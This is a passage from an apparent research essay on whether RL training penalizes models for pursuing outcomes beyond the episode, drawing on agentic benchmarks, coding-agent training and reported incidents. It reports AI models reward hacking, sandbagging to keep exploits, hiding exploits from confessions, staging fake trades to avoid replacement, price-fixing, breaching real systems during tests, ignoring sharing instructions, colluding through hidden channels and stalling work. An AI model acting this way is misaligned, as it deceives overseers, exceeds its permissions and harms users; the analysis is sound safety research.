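| Feature request with weak tests | Often, if the full feature is hard to build | Sometimes | Almost never |

The three tasks are alike as far as paperclips are concerned. Writing a letter or a comment in the code takes a little effort, and nobody is likely to read it.

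A model that wants reward in future episodes could fail on purpose to keep an easy maths problem in the mix, if developers drop problems once the model passes them 70% of the time. It could also leave an exploit unused. Xiaomi audits attempts throughout training and closes the exploits it discovers, so a model that uses one now may lose it later. Weak tests give the model more exploits to protect. But a single attempt has little influence, because fifteen others at the same task may solve the problem or use the exploit anyway. Unless the attempts coordinate, a model with this goal would usually do better to take the reward available now.

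Concern for the user is the goal most likely to reduce a model's reward, especially when the user wants a difficult feature and the tests cover only part of it. Developers can reduce this conflict by writing better tests or by changing the request. Rogero describes one way to change the request, called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. In Anthropic's experiments, this worked better than other methods at keeping reward hacking from spreading to other kinds of bad behaviour. One possible reason is that a model that takes a shortcut with permission isn't letting anybody down, so rewarding the shortcut is less likely to weaken its concern for users. However, researchers don't yet understand why the method works, and later experiments found gaps in it.

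## Agentic environments: long tasks, lasting state and side effects

A model working in a simulated office can email a customer on its third step and read the reply on its fortieth. Files, messages and bank balances persist from one action to the next, so an early choice can help or cause trouble later. If the trainer discards the environment after each attempt and nothing carries over to another episode, apparent tradeoffs between now and later are of three kinds: early work that brings benefits before the episode ends, side effects that the grader ignores, and upkeep that would help only after scoring stops.

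### Offices, websites and businesses

Many environments are copies of commercial software. Barber and Denain describe an imitation Airbnb, where the agent looks for the cheapest two-bedroom listing, and an imitation Bloomberg terminal, where it calculates the growth rates of a list of companies. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of Slack, the office messaging program, at around $300,000. Other tasks are small research projects, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. An employee of one company that builds environments estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

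*Agent World Model* (2026) describes training in synthetic environments, where a language model judges the result with the help of code. A completed task earns a reward of 1, a partly completed one 0.1, and anything else 0. A badly formatted tool call ends the attempt immediately and earns a negative reward. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent in imitations of real sessions with the company's product, with rewards for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice.

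The longest simulated periods are in tests. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has an agent run a software company with $1 million in starting cash. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates a year of online trading. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) puts the tested model in charge of a coffee roaster that trades with five other firms, all run by AI agents.

| Environment | Length of an attempt | What counts | Use |
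|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's coding tasks | Up to hundreds of tool calls | Quality of the code, with a penalty for length | Training |
| *Agent World Model* | Many tool calls | Whether the agent completed the task | Training |
| *CEO-Bench* | 500 simulated days | Cash at the end | Testing |
| *E-Commerce Bench* | 365 simulated days, up to 3,599 turns | Total assets at the end | Testing |
| *CoffeeBench* | 90 simulated days, up to 20 commands a day | Net income over the run | Testing |

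The business simulations test how already trained models respond to a scoring rule. They can't show how training on that rule would affect a model's goals, because they don't update the models' weights.

Simulated time also passes much faster than real time. If a developer were to train on final cash in a 500-day simulation, all 500 days would fall within one episode. But attempts are also getting longer in real time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that may act for hours, days or even weeks, while NVIDIA's recent agentic training had a two-hour limit.

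### Investments that pay off before the end

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task it has to decide what to keep. Cursor's agent writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that summary, sometimes several times in one attempt. Training applies the final reward to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. Each summary is therefore rewarded or penalized according to how the code turns out, perhaps hundreds of tool calls later, which favors summaries that preserve crucial details.

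An agent also needs to keep notes in *CEO-Bench*. Chen and colleagues clear its history at the start of each simulated week, about 70 times in a full run, leaving only its instructions and a memory file that it can edit. An agent that saved effort by writing nothing down would begin every week without knowing what it had tried.

Writing notes takes effort now but earns reward before the episode ends, so it doesn't set reward now against outcomes later. The same is true of digging up the buried chest in the coin example. In *CoffeeBench*, reading and writing notes doesn't even use up any of the simulated trading day. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about a tenth of its commands updating a memo of bills, forecasts and plans.

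In this kind of training, the final reward teaches the model to preserve whatever helps its score, which may not include everything the user asked for. For example, if a user says not to contact customers but the grader checks only a spreadsheet, the model loses no reward for dropping that instruction from its summary. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long attempts and trained them specifically to do better, which suggests that ordinary rewards for finishing the task had not been enough.

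An agent could also keep investing out of habit after the investment has stopped being useful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses an agent that has to pass through an unpleasant intermediate state to reach a valuable goal, and then must wait a long time for another chance at the goal. If the reward function gives the intermediate state even a small share of the goal's value, and the wait is long enough, the agent does best by staying there forever. By analogy, a developer who rewarded equipment maintenance might produce an agent that maintains equipment for its own sake. The agent would continue even when the work was no longer useful, but that wouldn't prove that it cared about what happened after the episode.

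Long tasks can also make wasted effort cheaper. Cursor's length penalty is

((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

where *x* combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and *k* and *q* control the shape of the curve. An extra unit of effort adds about 1 / (1 + *kx*)^*q* to the penalty. With *k* at 1 and *q* at 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, effort after the first 99 units costs a tenth as much as it does at the start. Cursor designed the penalty this way because a few extra steps matter more to a user with an easy request. But it also means that a model spending a few steps on some later outcome loses less reward for it late in a long task, so the effort cost is lowest in the tasks with the most opportunities.

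### Side effects that the grader ignores

For example, an agent asked to refund one order in a simulated shop might carelessly damage another customer's record. Under the rule in *Agent World Model*, it would still earn a reward of 1 if the judge considered the refund complete, the same as a careful agent that completes the refund.

As with tidy patches, a conflict arises only if care lowers the chance of success. Suppose checking the other records takes ten more tool calls, and the agent gets the format wrong in one call out of a thousand. About 1% of careful attempts then fail because of the extra calls. Care lowers the average reward by slightly more than 0.01, because a failed attempt receives a penalty as well as missing the reward of 1. This reduction is more than ten times the 0.001 reduction for effort in the earlier calculation.

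Sometimes harming others raises the reward. *CoffeeBench* scores a roaster on its own net income, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first partly by bargaining hard with farmers. It offered them 15% less than their asking price on average, compared with 2–9% less for the other models, and paid about $4 a kilogram instead of $5–7. Sugiura and colleagues conclude that this advantage was largely a transfer from the farms. Hard bargaining is normal business. In a more serious case, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a business evaluation after describing the practice as unethical.

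An agent that cared about the farmers would have paid them more and earned less. But the farmers lose money during the run, so the score would penalize concern for their welfare today as much as concern for their welfare next year. Ungraded harm sets reward now against a later outcome only if the harm continues, or appears to continue, after the episode. Counting every ungraded side effect would therefore overstate how often training penalizes long-term goals in particular. But a reward-hacking rate would leave out the roaster, because it broke no rule.

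Developers can adjust the reward to account for a side effect once they notice it. During training, Cursor saw its model start to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, which a future maintainer would have to read past. Cursor adds rewards to correct such habits as they appear. These additions can create small new conflicts. For example, Cursor penalizes the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. This makes sense if the model forgot them, but an agent that used the list to tell the developer what to do next week would presumably lose reward too.

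### When upkeep pays only after scoring stops

The last kind of tradeoff can occur even if the grader measures exactly what the designer intended. Suppose an agent runs a simulated factory for 100 days and its reward is the money it has at the end. Each day it can spend 50 on upkeep, which adds 10 to its income on each later day. Upkeep on day 1 returns 990, and upkeep on day 95 breaks even. On day 96 four days are left, so upkeep returns only 40 of the 50 spent.

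In the last five days of a simulation, even one that runs for 1,000 days, an agent whose only goal is to maximize reward skips the upkeep, while one that also has the goal of the factory doing well afterwards may pay for it.

| | 100-day simulation | 1,000-day simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a conflict | 5 | 5 |
| Share of days with a conflict | 5% | 0.5% |
| Share of episodes with a conflict | 100% | 100% |
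| Reward lost by paying for upkeep on all five days | 150 | 150 |
| That loss as a share of the most that upkeep can earn | 0.34% | 0.003% |

Making the episode ten times longer cuts the conflict rate per day to a tenth but leaves the rate per episode unchanged. The last row may matter more for training. Upkeep earns about a hundred times as much in the longer simulation, because there are ten times as many days on which to buy it and each purchase keeps earning for longer. The agent's sacrifice stays at 150, so its effect is hard to distinguish from the other reasons one attempt does better than another.

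The example also assumes that the agent knows when the simulation will end. If every day had a 1% chance of being the last, an average of 99 days would always remain, and upkeep would return an average of 990 whenever the agent bought it. An agent maximizing reward would keep paying for upkeep, and there would be no conflict on any day. A designer can get the same result with a fixed end date by adding the value of the factory's future income to the final score, as long as the valuation is right.

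### What agents do near the end

*CEO-Bench* has a fixed end date and counts only cash, so it should contain conflicts between reward now and outcomes later. In Claude Fable 5's best run, the agent wrote a plan on day 469 for the last five weeks. It cut weekly spending on operations, such as customer support, from $35,000 to $28,000, then $14,000 and finally $7,000. The agent seems to have cut upkeep because the run was about to end. For most of those weeks, its central forecast was still that 85% of customers would pay when their bills came due.

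Holding the spending at $35,000 would have cost another $63,000, about 0.5% of the $12.6 million the company had by then, and less if better support brought in any revenue. Results varied far more than that across the model's three runs, one of which went bankrupt even though all three began from the same random seed. If a developer trained on final cash, the update would mostly reflect whatever made one run go bankrupt and another reach $12.6 million.

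Two other successful runs ended with plenty of cash and no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol gradually reduced its customer base to zero by day 420 and finished with $11.3 million. Claude Opus 4.8 lost all its customers midway through the simulation and finished with $2.4 million. Either company would get the same score as one with the same cash and thousands of subscribers, though a real owner would value the two very differently.

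These runs are only suggestive. Chen and colleagues selected each model's best run for analysis, and competition or falling demand could also explain why an agent let its customers go. Eighty days before the end is also early to stop investing. They tried a 50-day version, but no model made money in it, and they don't report whether the agents cut upkeep sooner. Also, 25 of the 48 full-length runs went bankrupt. An agent that fails on day 190 never reaches the last few weeks, so every episode contains an end-of-horizon conflict only if every episode reaches its planned end.

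*CoffeeBench* is a better test, because Sugiura and colleagues changed how the accounts were closed. In one set of 30-day runs, they told both roasters to make $8,000 in net income or be replaced. One GPT-6 Astra agent proposed a swap to its rival, which ran on the same model. Each would sell the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times its cost, on 90-day payment terms, so there would be, in the agent's words, "no payment due in this cycle".

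The two roasters made the trade on day 7. Each recorded a profit of almost $12,000 and kept the kilogram of coffee it had bought on its books at $12,000. The loss would appear only when the firm sold the coffee or wrote it down, and payment was not due until more than two months after the run ended. One roaster turned away orders from both retailers because filling them would have meant roasting the expensive kilogram.

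When Sugiura and colleagues wrote down overpriced stock at the end of the run, inflated trades mostly stopped being profitable. Across four choices of rival, the number of runs with such a trade fell from six of twelve to one of twelve.

| Model running the rival roaster | Runs with an inflated trade, no closing valuation | With closing valuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
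| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

This is good evidence that what a score counts at the end can change what agents do weeks earlier. Even with the correction, though, the two GPT-6 Astra agents stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers before the end and sold it to each other at the highest price the valuation would accept.

The end date can't be the whole explanation either. In the main 90-day runs, which had the closing valuation but no target, no agent under test traded with its rival or sent it a message. When there was a target, one added sentence in the prompt, either warning of an audit or prohibiting fraud, stopped the inflated trades. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never agreed to an inflated trade, although it had the same target and end date. It objected that the trade had no economic substance, which is a reason to refuse on any day, so its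 refusal doesn't show that it cared about later outcomes.

*E-Commerce Bench* counts total assets instead of cash alone, so an agent that buys useful stock in the last week should lose less than it would under *CEO-Bench*'s rule. Scoring assets probably reduces conflicts between reward and later outcomes at the end of a task without removing them, because a final balance is unlikely to include everything a successor would care about, such as customers' trust.

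### Whether actions in training reach the real world

The factory simulation ends after day 100, so a model that maintains the factory until then gives up reward without any later benefit. A model's actions can have real later outcomes only if they can affect something outside the environment, and the main developers have recently been closing the routes that make this possible.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says that the company contains models in sandboxes during research and now runs its frontier training without live internet access. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the move to offline environments and the use of the company's strongest models to look for weaknesses in them. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, notes that the change followed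 a series of incidents. The change applies to one company's frontier models. Cursor's coding agent, for example, runs code in an isolated container but can search the web, although a search normally changes nothing on the sites it finds.

Most documented side effects on outside systems come from tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases that affected a server, a sensitive form on a real website and data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. Some involved US federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for internal evaluations.

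More serious cases had come to light earlier in the year, in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to be offline. In one, a harmful software package reached 15 outside systems. In another, a company lost records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, all from evaluations, and no others as severe. It is the largest published search of its kind, and it suggests that serious outside harm in Anthropic's training is very rare. But like a reward-hacking rate, it doesn't count the times a model had a chance to cause harm and declined to take it.

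A side effect can also outlast the attempt without hurting anyone. During an OpenAI evaluation on the NanoGPT speedrun, a model posted its improved training method to the contest's public code repository, although it was told to share results only on the company's internal Slack. OpenAI closed the contribution quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. Evaluation scores don't normally update the model, so the model was neither rewarded nor penalized for the posting.

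Cutting off internet access reduces the number of real later outcomes, but, as in the coding example, a model that mistakes a simulated customer for a real one can still give up reward for the customer's sake. Mistaking a real environment for a simulated one is more dangerous. In the most serious of the cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with stronger evidence, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

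Anthropic searched its training data for why a model would dismiss consequences outside its task and found no single cause. One possible cause is long training in disposable copies of offices and websites. Similar biased reasoning appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts, but it didn't become more common as training went on, so the environments probably weren't rewarding it directly.

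## Training in which one episode affects another

If the trainer deletes the environment after each episode, a tree that the model plants to produce coins in later episodes never produces any. If the model's actions in one episode can affect the next, the model can give up reward now for a better outcome later. This matters most for a model whose goal is reward in future episodes, because isolated tasks give such a model few ways to pursue that goal.

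When one episode affects another, training may either discourage or reinforce giving up reward now for a later outcome, depending on the algorithm. A small experiment from 2020 produced both results.

### A game against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against itself. In each round it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on its choice in the previous round:

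| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the current round's reward by 0.5 and reduces the next round's by 1. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. An agent whose objective includes the next round's reward therefore faces a conflict in every round between reward now and reward in the next.

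The researchers set the training algorithm to count only the current round's reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect. Cooperation, though it sounds like the better result, meant that training had become sensitive to something other than that reward. Agents trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method almost always defected. This fits the earlier formula for training pressure, since cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 0.5 every time. With the learning scale set to 1, cooperation would fall from 50% of choices to 1% in about nine updates.

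Adding population-based training changed the result. This method trains many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, ranked here by their reward in the latest round. An agent that has been cooperating for a while earns 0 in that round and one that has been defecting earns −0.5, so the cooperators get copied. Large populations often ended up cooperating, especially when replacements were frequent. The reward was unchanged, and each agent's own learning was still just as short-sighted.

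This is partly because selection acts over a longer period than a single round. But cooperation also appeared when the replacements came after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favored cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is now benefiting from it.

The same correlation can mislead Q-learning, which uses no population and keeps a running estimate of the reward that each action brings. While an agent is mostly defecting, its defections tend to follow other defections and earn −0.5. While it is mostly cooperating, its cooperation tends to follow earlier cooperation and earns 0. The estimates for the two actions can then be about equal, although defecting earns more in any given round. In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

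None of these agents needed a goal about the future. In the policy-gradient version, the whole policy was one adjustable number. The experiment shows that the true episode can be longer than the designer intended, as in Carlsmith's game of giving ten points to the next day's agent. A developer who trains several versions of a model and continues from the best one is doing a slow form of population-based training by hand, and could lengthen the episode without noticing.

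Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. They moved the agents between copies of the game, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever agent arrived next. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary training, although it still reached about 20% with ten agents and replacements after every round. The remedy did not work well in their more realistic test, a simulated news recommender whose suggestions changed what its readers liked and which readers stayed. In that test, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers faster.

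### Three ways to lose reward for a later episode

Woodruff and Mallen argued in March 2026 that current training seems to put little pressure on models that want reward beyond the episode, and that this is unlikely to last. They suspect that many reward-seeking models start out wanting reward beyond the episode. Pretraining text usually refers to an AI by its model name, as if all its copies were one thing, and developers then train a consistent character into it. A model that thinks of itself this way may want reward for every copy. They cite weak evidence from a model that researchers had built to reward hack. When it was asked to write a prompt for a classifier that would detect reward hacking, it deliberately wrote a faulty one, even though nobody was going to apply the classifier to that episode.

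Whether training narrows this goal depends on whether acting on it loses reward. Woodruff and Mallen describe three situations in which it would.

One example is confession training, in which the developer asks the model to explain honestly what it did after the main task and rewards the explanation separately. If the model admits that it exploited a weak test, the developers may fix the test, and later copies will lose an easy source of reward. A model that cares about those copies therefore has a reason to hide the exploit and accept a low score on the confession, while a model that cares only about the confession's reward will tell everything.

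This case depends on treating the confession as a separate episode, although it comes from the same conversation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on models that seek reward and similar things, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one. This fits the definition used so far. Under it, one transcript can contain two episodes, and several transcripts with a joint reward can form a single episode.

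The conflict could be fairly frequent. If a developer with Xiaomi's rate of reward hacking asked for a confession after every attempt, up to 2% of the confessions would involve the conflict. If hiding a hack lost half a point of reward on average, the pattern of hiding hacks would lose up to 0.01 per confession, averaged over all confessions. That is ten times the 0.001 of reward lost to effort in the earlier table. This assumes the grader can usually recognize a false confession. A grader that can't would not push the model toward honesty, and might even reward the lie.

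The second situation is when several copies of a model work on one codebase, and a copy may be able to help another at the expense of its own subtask. Woodruff and Mallen expect developers to reward each subtask separately, because a score for the whole project gives little information about which actions were good. A copy that helped another in this way would then lose reward.

The third is tampering to increase reward in later episodes, for example by influencing an evaluator, shifting the mix of tasks or leaving clues for the next copy of the model. This takes effort, and a monitor may penalize it. Even when it works, the reward arrives too late to count toward the episode in which the model tampered.

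Unlike a paperclip maximizer, a model that wants future reward would regularly see such opportunities, so Woodruff and Mallen think it would make more mistakes that lose reward. They also think the correction would be small, because training would only have to narrow the model's idea of whose reward counts, not replace its goal of reward.

Alternatively, the model may learn to hide the goal instead of losing it. Which of these happens is the main uncertainty behind their tentative 55% odds, given earlier, on the narrow goal. They favour the narrow goal partly because they doubt that near-future models will be good at holding back, and partly because they expect some contact between episodes. They also note that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identified with the single conversation. But they don't know whether a model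 that loses reward this way tends to change its goal or only its strategy. They also aren't confident that a narrow goal would last after training, because a model could pick up a wider one from other copies' notes.

### Teams of agents

Woodruff and Mallen's premise that current training with verifiable rewards doesn't involve several agents interacting was already doubtful when they published it. The month before, the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had described using reinforcement learning to train an "agent swarm", in which one agent, the orchestrator, splits up a job and hands the parts to others. Zhang's survey of such training, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), reports that the swarm could grow to 100 subagents, and to 300 in the next version.

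According to Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, the developer freezes the subagents and trains only the orchestrator, which divides the job among them. The orchestrator earns reward for the quality of the final result, for getting subagents to work in parallel, and for the share of subtasks they complete. The last two rewards are meant to stop it from giving everything to one subagent or inventing pointless subtasks. If a subagent neglected its own subtask to help another, training would neither encourage nor discourage this, because a frozen subagent receives no updates. For the orchestrator, the whole job is one episode, so the benefit of dividing it well comes within that episode. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* still describes the same method alongside the company's newer K3 Swarm model.

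Other designs do update the members of a team, and then the division of reward decides whether helping is a sacrifice. Suppose an agent can spend time on a function that a teammate needs. This lowers its own chance of passing by 10 percentage points and raises the teammate's by 40. If each agent's reward depends only on its own part, helping loses 0.1. If the teammate's result also counts, with a weight of *w*, helping changes the reward by

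0.4*w* − 0.1

so it pays whenever *w* is above a quarter. With equal weights, the agents share an episode and there is no conflict between them.

Of the papers Zhang collected, ten use a shared team reward, four reward agents individually, and fifteen combine several kinds of reward. Zhang chose the papers to build a classification and warns against treating the counts as shares of the field. But the counts show that the separate rewards Woodruff and Mallen expect are only one of several designs in use. Their reason for expecting separate rewards is still good, because a shared score reveals less about each member's contribution as the team grows.

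Zhang could not tell in May 2026 whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained their coding agents to coordinate. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on an incident in which its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI wrote there that it trains its frontier models to communicate through a collaboration tool, and that a model can launch a few subagents and delegate work to them. This training teaches teamwork within an episode if the agents share a reward, but it creates the conflict that Woodruff and Mallen describe if OpenAI grades each agent on its own part.

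### Contact that nobody planned

In the same investigation, OpenAI reviewed the recorded reasoning of models in training and found that, in rare cases, agents in training attempts that were supposed to be separate had communicated through improvised channels when the collaboration tool was switched off. An agent would leave a note in a shared service, often just as a memory aid. Another agent would find the note, infer that another agent was present, and start using the service to cooperate. To illustrate, OpenAI made up a typical message in which an agent gives the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another.

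Training reinforced this behaviour. In one run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data the agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

Woodruff and Mallen's argument suggests the opposite, that training would discourage a model from spending effort on other episodes. The swap of answers suggests why it might not. Taking an answer raises an agent's own reward, while giving one takes a little effort and helps only another agent. But an update usually reinforces an attempt as a whole. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, taking raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, and giving lowers it by one. An attempt that includes both still earns 0.29 more on average than one that includes neither, so training makes both habits more common. Taking without giving would earn another 0.01,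 but selection on a difference that small is slow. This resembles the correlation in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation got credit for a benefit that came with it.

OpenAI attributes the behavior to the models generalizing from training with the collaboration tool, where cooperating earns reward. The two explanations are compatible, and neither requires the models to have the goal of getting reward for other copies. A habit of helping other agents would look the same in the records.

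That habit can be strong enough to put an agent's own score at risk. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that during the evaluation behind the incident, some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. Some of these agents had little of their budget left, so they may not have given up much. This was also an evaluation, and in training the same choice would have lost reward if the experiment went wrong.

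### Training on live users

It is hardest to keep one episode from affecting another when a model learns from people who keep coming back. In online training, a developer repeatedly updates a model on its recent interactions with users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the weights, and tests the new version for regressions before releasing it.

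The episode is shorter than the five-hour cycle, however, because most interactions are short and Composer typically gets feedback on an edit within an hour. An annoyed reply in that hour can affect the reward, but a fault that the user discovers next week can't. The five-hour cycle produces a series of closely related models that work for the same people on the same code. Each version has to work with the previous version's edits, so adding a comment or a tidy interface could raise a later reward while slightly lowering the current one.

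The mix of users can change too. If people who dislike a certain style of work stop using Composer, later rewards will come from those who remain. Krueger and colleagues built this effect into their news recommender. Jackson and colleagues don't report anything like it, but in a comparison on live traffic, they found that the trained version's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Both measures are better signs of lasting value than passing a test in a sandbox.

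They also describe two bad habits that Composer learned, each of which may or may not have involved a conflict between reward now and a later outcome.

In the first case, Composer sometimes produced a broken tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so a broken call avoided a negative reward. The discarded examples can't have taught the habit directly, since they produced no update. More likely, each penalized failure made other responses to hard tasks more probable, including the broken call. The model could exploit this flaw in the reward without having any goal about the future. However, a model with the goal of helping the user would have been penalized more often, because it would have made an honest attempt. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

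More worryingly, a model trying to protect a goal from training could use such a flaw, because a discarded attempt doesn't change the weights. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that Composer had this aim. But for a model that did, the flaw would have removed the conflict between avoiding an unwelcome update and avoiding a penalty.

In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Suppose an edit has a 40% chance of earning 1 and a 60% chance of earning −1. Making the edit earns −0.2 on average, while asking a question earns 0. The user might still prefer the attempt, since a good edit can save hours and a bad one takes a minute to undo. As in the first case, the way Cursor calculated the reward caused the problem, but the conflict is less clear here because asking a question sometimes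 serves the user best. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Both habits harmed users mostly within the session, so they would count as conflicts with a later outcome only where the missing work still mattered afterwards. Neither increased reward in future episodes, so they are weak evidence about goals that extend beyond the episode, but they show how quickly a model can learn to exploit a gap in the reward during live training.

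Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark, and that each attempted hack amounts to a bug report. This is persuasive for faults that people notice within the hour, but users would miss slower harm as easily as a test does. Cursor expects feedback to improve as agents take on longer background jobs, because users will then return every few hours and judge a finished result. Feedback would be rarer, but more of the consequences would fall within the episode.

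### The goblins

A developer can also reuse a model's outputs in later training. In an example from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later models used it even more. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses.

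OpenAI found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score responses higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI had applied the reward only to responses with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. OpenAI also used some of the model's outputs as examples to imitate in later training, and it found many goblins in the examples used for GPT-5.5. That model had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit of mentioning them even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

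One model's rewarded outputs therefore helped to shape its successor, which is an effect beyond the episode. But the immediate reward did not conflict with the later effect. Mentioning a goblin earned more reward at the time and also made goblins more common later, so neither would have led training to discourage it.

The same would be true of a model that deliberately tried to influence its successors this way. Its message would be passed on only in an attempt that scored well, as with the letter about paperclips, so sacrificing reward would be counterproductive. Reusing outputs therefore lets a model change a later outcome, but that outcome rarely conflicts with reward now, so training puts hardly any pressure on the model not to try. OpenAI removed the goblins by dropping the reward and filtering the training data. It could do so because employees and users had noticed the word, and a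 subtler pattern would be harder to filter.

The favourite word spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. If a reward in one narrow setting can change a habit everywhere, a modest number of conflicts, such as those over confessions or shared projects, might change how a model treats later episodes in general. But a favourite word is much simpler than a goal, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot gave harmful advice mostly to the users who rewarded it.

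### What would change the conflict rate

The table gives judgements of how each development would affect a model whose goal is reward in future episodes. These judgements are based on how the training works, not on a count.

| Change in training | Can the model affect later episodes? | Conflicts with reward now |
|---|---|---|
| Agents share work, each graded on its own part | Yes | More |
| Agents share work and one reward | Only beyond the project | Fewer |
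| Notes carry over from one episode to the next | Yes | More |
| Online training with returning users | Yes | More |
| Successful outputs reused as examples | Yes | Hardly any change |
| Longer episodes | Less, as later events move inside the episode | Fewer per decision |
| Sealed environments | Hardly at all | Fewer |

Memory could have the largest effect because it can create a conflict in every episode. Suppose an agent begins each task with notes from the previous one, and writing good notes lowers its reward by 0.02 but raises the next episode's by 0.05. If the developer scores each episode separately, the earlier formula implies that training would reduce good note-writing from half of rollouts to 1% in about 230 updates. For a conflict that arises in only one episode in a thousand, the same reduction would take 9,190 updates, even if the behavior lowered reward by 25 times as much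 each time.

A developer who wants useful notes won't accept that, and will probably score a series of tasks together. Over ten tasks, writing notes every time loses 0.2 in reward and gains 0.45. The series is now one episode, so only the last notes lose reward, just as upkeep loses money only in the last days of the simulated factory. Commercial pressure will probably have the same effect in general, because developers have a reason to reward cooperation between episodes wherever it is useful, and rewarding it removes the conflict.

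Longer episodes have their own drawback. Redwood Research points out that a model seeking reward only within the episode is relatively safe when the episode is short, because it has little time to do anything drastic. If the model treats a whole deployment as one episode, seizing control of its reward could become worthwhile. Extending the episode therefore reduces the conflict between reward now and outcomes later partly by lengthening the period over which the model seeks reward.

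Developers are moving to sealed environments, which should remove many of the unplanned channels. But OpenAI also plans to expand training on interactions between agents, partly so that models learn not to trust messages from unverified sources. There will probably be less accidental contact and more deliberate contact, which developers at least know about and decide how to reward.

Sealed training environments protect the outside world and other training runs. But if a model wants future reward, they also remove situations in which that goal would lead it to earn less reward. A developer could keep the environment sealed and still apply some training pressure against the goal by letting one episode affect another inside it, for instance by grading confessions separately from the work they describe.

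## How the frequency could be measured

Developers could replace guesses such as "rarely" and "sometimes" with measured rates. Researchers already count flaws in tests and cases of reward hacking, and they could adapt the same methods to count conflicts between reward now and outcomes later. People could label a sample of episodes to estimate how common these conflicts are, or a language model could label many more. To learn more about how much the conflicts matter, researchers could compare the rewards of models with different goals, or trace how training episodes changed a model.

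### Labelling a sample by hand

Labellers first have to fix a goal and a unit. Suppose the goal is the later welfare of a project's maintainers, and the unit is a coding task. The labellers then need a codebook, which is a set of written rules for deciding each case. It might ask:

- Could the model have done something that would leave the maintainers better off next month?
- Would doing it have earned less reward than the best alternative?
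- Did any attempt at the task do it?

The first two answers decide whether the task contains a conflict, and the third shows whether the model acts on it.

A transcript contains the reward for what the model did, but not for what it could have done. In coding tasks, labellers can measure the missing reward instead of guessing it. They can write a more careful patch, or have another model write one, and run it through the same tests several times. This takes longer than reading a transcript.

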